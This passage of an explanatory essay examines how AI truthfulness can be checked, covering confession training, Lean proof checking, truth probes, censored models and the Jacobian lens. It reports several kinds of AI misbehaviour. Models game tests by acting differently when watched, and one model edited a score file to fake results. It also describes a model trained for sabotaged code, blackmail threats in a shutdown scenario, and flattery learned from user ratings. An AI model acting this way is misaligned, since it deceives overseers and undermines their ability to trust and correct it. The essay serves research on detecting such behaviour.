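The latest model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reported OpenAI's warning that fixed tests cover only known problems and that models may adjust their answers to score well. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since OpenAI had found that models which reason more about how they are being tested followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

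A model can also become less accurate when its manner changes. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers and flatter people less. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. On one set of health questions, its answers were about 12 per cent shorter and its score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. A blunter model may therefore seem more honest to people without being better informed.

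### Missing facts and mistaken judges

Honesty training can't supply a fact that the model lacks, just as retraining the warehouse assistant didn't correct the clerk's double entry. Most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's work came from similar gaps in what the model knew. Rewarding honesty more strongly wouldn't fix these gaps, which require better information or better checking.

The people or programs that grade a model's answers during training can also be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. According to Infobae, the company had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings. The users may have sincerely liked the answers, but rewarding those answers taught the model to please them.

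Confession training is meant to avoid this by having the grader check an admission, which is usually easier than checking the whole answer. But the model still has an incentive to be honest only when the grader is more likely to accept an honest admission than a false denial. If a model hides a flaw in a program so well that the grader never finds it, the grader will accept every denial, and an honest admission can at best earn the same reward. A human simulator could therefore earn as much reward as an honest model by admitting only the faults its judges can find.

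Li et al. and Wang et al. instead train on cases that people can label and hope that the honesty carries over to cases that people can't. The secret side constraint offers some evidence that it does. Someone who couldn't read the encrypted instruction couldn't tell whether the model's denial was true. The trained model revealed the instruction most of the time, which it could not have done if it had only reported what such a person would believe.

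This is some evidence against the assumption in Friedl and colleagues' theorem that training favors neither an honest agent nor one that merely satisfies its judge. But the encryption only shifted each letter by 19 places in the alphabet, which a person could easily work out. Wang and colleagues could also score the answers by decoding the instruction. If nobody could decode the secret, they would need another way to tell whether the training had worked.

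## How truthfulness could be verified

The most direct way to check an answer is to compare it with the facts. This works only for questions that someone can settle independently, and it doesn't show whether the system believes its answer. Some researchers look inside the network for evidence of belief. Others propose building a separate model of the world and checking the system against it.

### Known answers and forecasts

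If an evaluator asks a system 300 questions, chosen at random from a large collection with known answers, and it gets them all right, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it would get less than 1 per cent of the whole collection wrong. This is because a system with a higher error rate would pass the test less than one time in 20. But the conclusion doesn't extend to other kinds of question, since a system may know every capital city and still be wrong about the side effects of a rare drug. And if the system saw the collection during training, it may do worse on new questions even of the same kind.

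Forecasts of future events avoid the problem of memorised answers. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (x − o)², where x is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Consider 100 days, 30 of them rainy. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, and scores 0.21. Another gives 60 per cent on 40 of the days, 24 of which are rainy, and 10 per cent on the other 60, six of which are rainy. She is just as well calibrated but scores 0.15, because her forecasts better separate wet days from dry ones.

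Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, so users have to assume that a system's accuracy about next month carries over to more distant events. A system with a hidden aim could also forecast accurately for years and then mislead people on the one question that affects its aim. Where a forecast can cause the event it predicts, as with the bank run in Bengio's proposal, scoring for accuracy may reward the forecast that caused the harm.

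### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, people can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so it also works for proofs written by an untrusted language model.

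On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof.

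A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 to be right or fixable but thinks some of the proofs not checked in Lean will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

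Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on such a sign error, but a manuscript can contain an error of this kind and still come with a valid Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong argument for the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1 and the original equals 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean's check established that the theorem was true, but it was no evidence for the argument they had supplied.

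They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, before the release of the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a paper and Lean code. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. In another step, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

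Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians still have to check the written proof, because the computer checked only the one in Lean.

Lean also can't check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that the wholesaler's stock never falls below zero after the assistant has promised boxes to customers, and represents the numbers of boxes as natural numbers. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 40 − 60 = 0. The theorem is then true however many boxes the assistant promises. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the wholesaler has enough boxes to keep those promises,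 and a person has to notice the problem.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this problem is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. This is a worst-case result, so mathematicians can still check a particular translation into a formal statement. If they care only about whether the theorem is true, a proof checker still saves them much work, because they have to read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

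Understanding the proof is harder. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, Lean's main library, which people wrote. An intermediate claim can shorten a proof because the author proves it once and uses it several times. Yet 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent of mathlib's. Someone comparing such a proof with a manuscript has to read many claims that don't shorten the proof.

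The release also gives little evidence of how truthful the model is in general. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. A model that wrote a confident false proof for each of these would be much less trustworthy than one that reported failure, but both could have the same published successes. Outsiders know even less about another result that OpenAI announced on 26 October, which concerns the mathematical foundations of a theory in particle physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

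A proof checker such as Lean can't settle most questions of fact either. Harry Shearer's birthplace, for example, doesn't follow from any axioms. Someone could add the assumption that he was born in Los Angeles, but Lean would also accept the false assumption that he was born in London.

### Training a truth probe

An auditor who wants to know what a system believes, and not only whether its answers are true, can try to read the belief from its activations. Most truth probes use logistic regression. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe calculates

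p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b until p is close to 1 for the examples labelled honest or true and close to 0 for the others. The language model doesn't change. The important test is how well the probe then classifies statements unlike its training examples.

In 2022, Burns and his co-authors introduced a method that relied on consistency instead of labels. The following year, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann argued that neither this method nor probes trained on labelled data reliably detected what a model believes, partly because both did badly on negated sentences.

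Researchers have since changed the examples on which they train probes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same sentence from the model, such as one naming the blue whale as the largest mammal, but in one the user has told the model to be accurate, and in the other to give false information. The probe therefore can't tell them apart by the sentence's wording. However, the sentence is equally true in both, so the probe may learn to recognise the effect of an instruction to deceive rather than whether what the model writes is false.

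### Censored models with known secrets

Testing a lie detector requires false statements from a model that has the right information. Lies that researchers train into a model may be unusually easy to detect, so the study of censored models uses models from Chinese developers instead. The developers train these models to avoid or deny certain facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models occasionally answer correctly anyway, which suggests that they have the information.

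The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. To establish the facts, they asked GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, each question 20 times. They kept claims that appeared in at least three answers and that another model confirmed, which gave more than 1,500 facts.

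A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26 per cent of these facts when the researchers asked each question ten times. After honesty training on unrelated subjects, it revealed 73 per cent. The training examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must already have contained them.

Another method worked without training. The researchers gave a model an unfinished document that quoted a censored AI's evasive answer and then introduced an unbiased AI's answer, which the model had to write. DeepSeek-R1 revealed 87 per cent of the facts this way, up from 26 per cent. It seems to have withheld them only in its usual role as an assistant.

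The researchers then tested whether they could detect the false answers. The table shows how often four methods flagged false and truthful answers. A good detector would flag false answers often and truthful ones rarely.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, false answers flagged (%) | Qwen3-32B, truthful answers flagged (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B, false answers flagged (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B, truthful answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
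| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 89.8 | 6.1 | 99.1 | 6.5 |
| Censored model judges it as another model's answer | 80.9 | 8.3 | 95.5 | 29.0 |
| Censored model is asked whether its own answer was inaccurate | 77.6 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 51.6 |
| Probe | 85.7 | 43.0 | 68.7 | 3.2 |

Censored models judged answers surprisingly well when asked to treat them as another model's work. The larger model did almost as well as the uncensored judge. Asking the same models to admit their mistakes was much less reliable, and the smaller one admitted errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

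The probes made different errors on the two models. On the larger one, the probe caught most of the false answers but also flagged 43 per cent of the truthful ones. The researchers had set the threshold to flag only 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, so this probe may have been reacting partly to the subject matter. On the smaller model, the probe rarely flagged a truthful answer but missed almost a third of the false ones, which someone using it to certify answers would pass as true.

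These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the methods in some respects. The researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which are probably the hardest to classify. They also chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. A model that never revealed a fact might be harder to catch, and if only the model knew that fact, outsiders would have no correct answer to check against. Even under these favourable conditions, no method removed all the false answers.

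### Reading words a model hasn't written

Monitoring a model's chain of thought reveals only what the model writes down, but a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described the Jacobian lens, a way to read some of this unwritten reasoning. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later.

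*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the mathematics. At each layer, the network has a list of activations h for every token, and later layers update this list until the final one determines the next token. The lens measures how a small change to the list at layer ℓ would change the final list, at the same token or a later one. It averages the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

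J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying the current activations h_ℓ by J_ℓ estimates their usual effect on the final list. The model's last step then turns this estimate into a score for every token, and researchers read the tokens with the highest scores. Averaging matters because an activation might make a word more likely in a single text for reasons peculiar to that text. The average picks out activations that generally make the model ready to use the word.

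Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the patterns found this way the J-space. It reports that only a few dozen concepts are active in the J-space at once, and that the J-space makes up under 10 per cent of the network's internal activity. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. The researchers claim only that the J-space does a similar job, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

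To test whether the model uses these patterns, the researchers changed them. In one experiment, they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so all four answers depended on the same pattern.

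Deleting the J-space reduced Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but Claude could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before.

Like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, these experiments show that the model uses the representations the researchers read. They also make part of an implicit world model readable and editable, but unlike the Othello-GPT work, they do not need a record of the true state to train on. The edits do not change the facts stored in the network's weights, however. Replacing "France" with "China" changes only the answers in that text.

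The lens has already helped in audits. Testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file that contained the score instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model wrote the false numbers. Researchers trained another model to write subtly sabotaged code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even at the start of ordinary coding tasks.

Anthropic also examined a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in this test, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. This is a problem for any test that judges a system only by what it does, including a test of honesty, because good behaviour may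 depend partly on the system recognising the test.

A list of words does not state what a model believes. "Fake" appeared in the blackmail test, where it seems to have described the situation, and in the model trained to sabotage code, where it presumably described the code. The researchers worked out the meaning from the context, but someone who doesn't know what a model is hiding could easily guess wrong. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss a name such as "Los Angeles", though the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

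A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish, so part of the network was still using the correct language. If a belief is whatever a system uses as true, the J-space held only one of two conflicting beliefs. Reading the J-space would have shown what Claude was ready to report, but not everything it was acting on.

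This matters for a human simulator, the reporter that tells people what they would believe anyway. Its activations might contain the human answer, ready to put into words, while the information about the stolen diamond remained in parts of the network that the lens doesn't read. Developers could also make the lens less useful by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its J-space even without an interruption, and its behaviour improved. Training a model to give false denials might also change what the lens shows.

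### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers would put the explicit world model outside the AI system and use it to check what the system does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, propose a design with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system affects the world.
- **A safety specification** states, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable.
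- **A verifier** produces a proof, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Marcus wants an AI system to reason with an explicit world model, but this proposal requires one only for the people checking the system. The system itself could be a neural network with only an implicit model, so someone could agree with Sutton about how to build capable systems and still want an explicit model to verify them.

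Suppose the wholesaler wants a guarantee that its assistant will rarely promise hinges it can't deliver. The world model would describe the stock, the orders and the chance that each delivery arrives late. The specification might cap the chance of a broken promise at one in a thousand. The verifier would have to prove that this limit holds for every order the assistant might accept. If that were too hard to prove for a large network, ordinary program code could check each promise before the assistant sent it.

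The main objection is that the proof is about the model, and the model may be wrong. Let ε be the highest chance of a violation that the proof allows if the world model is right in every respect that matters. Then

P(violation) ≤ ε + P(the world model is wrong).

If ε is 0.001 (0.1 per cent) but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model omits something important, such as a leaking roof, the total risk could be as high as 5.1 per cent. A better proof can reduce only the 0.1 per cent. To reduce the rest, people have to compare the model with the world, and that comparison has the same limits as checking against known answers and forecasts.

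Defenders reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. If nobody knows how often deliveries are late, the model can include a range of probabilities, and the proof can cover all of them, but a wide enough range would rule out almost every promise. A program can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and stop the assistant when the two diverge. This helps if the mismatch shows up before any harm is done, but the leak might go unnoticed until a customer arrives to collect the hinges.

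The best argument for an explicit model is that people can inspect it and argue about its assumptions, which they can't do with a network's weights. Bengio's Scientist AI would make a little of this possible by writing out its causal claims. But Cyc shows how much work it takes to describe even common sense by hand. An AI system could write most of the model, but people would then have to check that its terms mean what they appear to mean. Bastounis and colleagues found this problem even in mathematics, where definitions are exact. It would probably be worse with terms such as "harm".

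The clearest progress by late 2026 is in writing proofs. OpenAI's release included many machine-checked proofs, which suggests that AI systems could do much of the verifier's work. There has been no comparable progress on world models or specifications, and a proof's usefulness depends on both. LawZero's planned guardrail is less ambitious, since it would use a learned predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm rather than prove an upper limit on that chance.

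A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. The guarantee about deliveries would not stop the assistant from lying about how strong the hinges are. A general guarantee of truthfulness would require translating every sentence the assistant might write into a formal claim that can be checked against the world model. That is feasible for a statement about the number of boxes on a shelf, but much harder for advice on whether the hinges will suit an old oak door.
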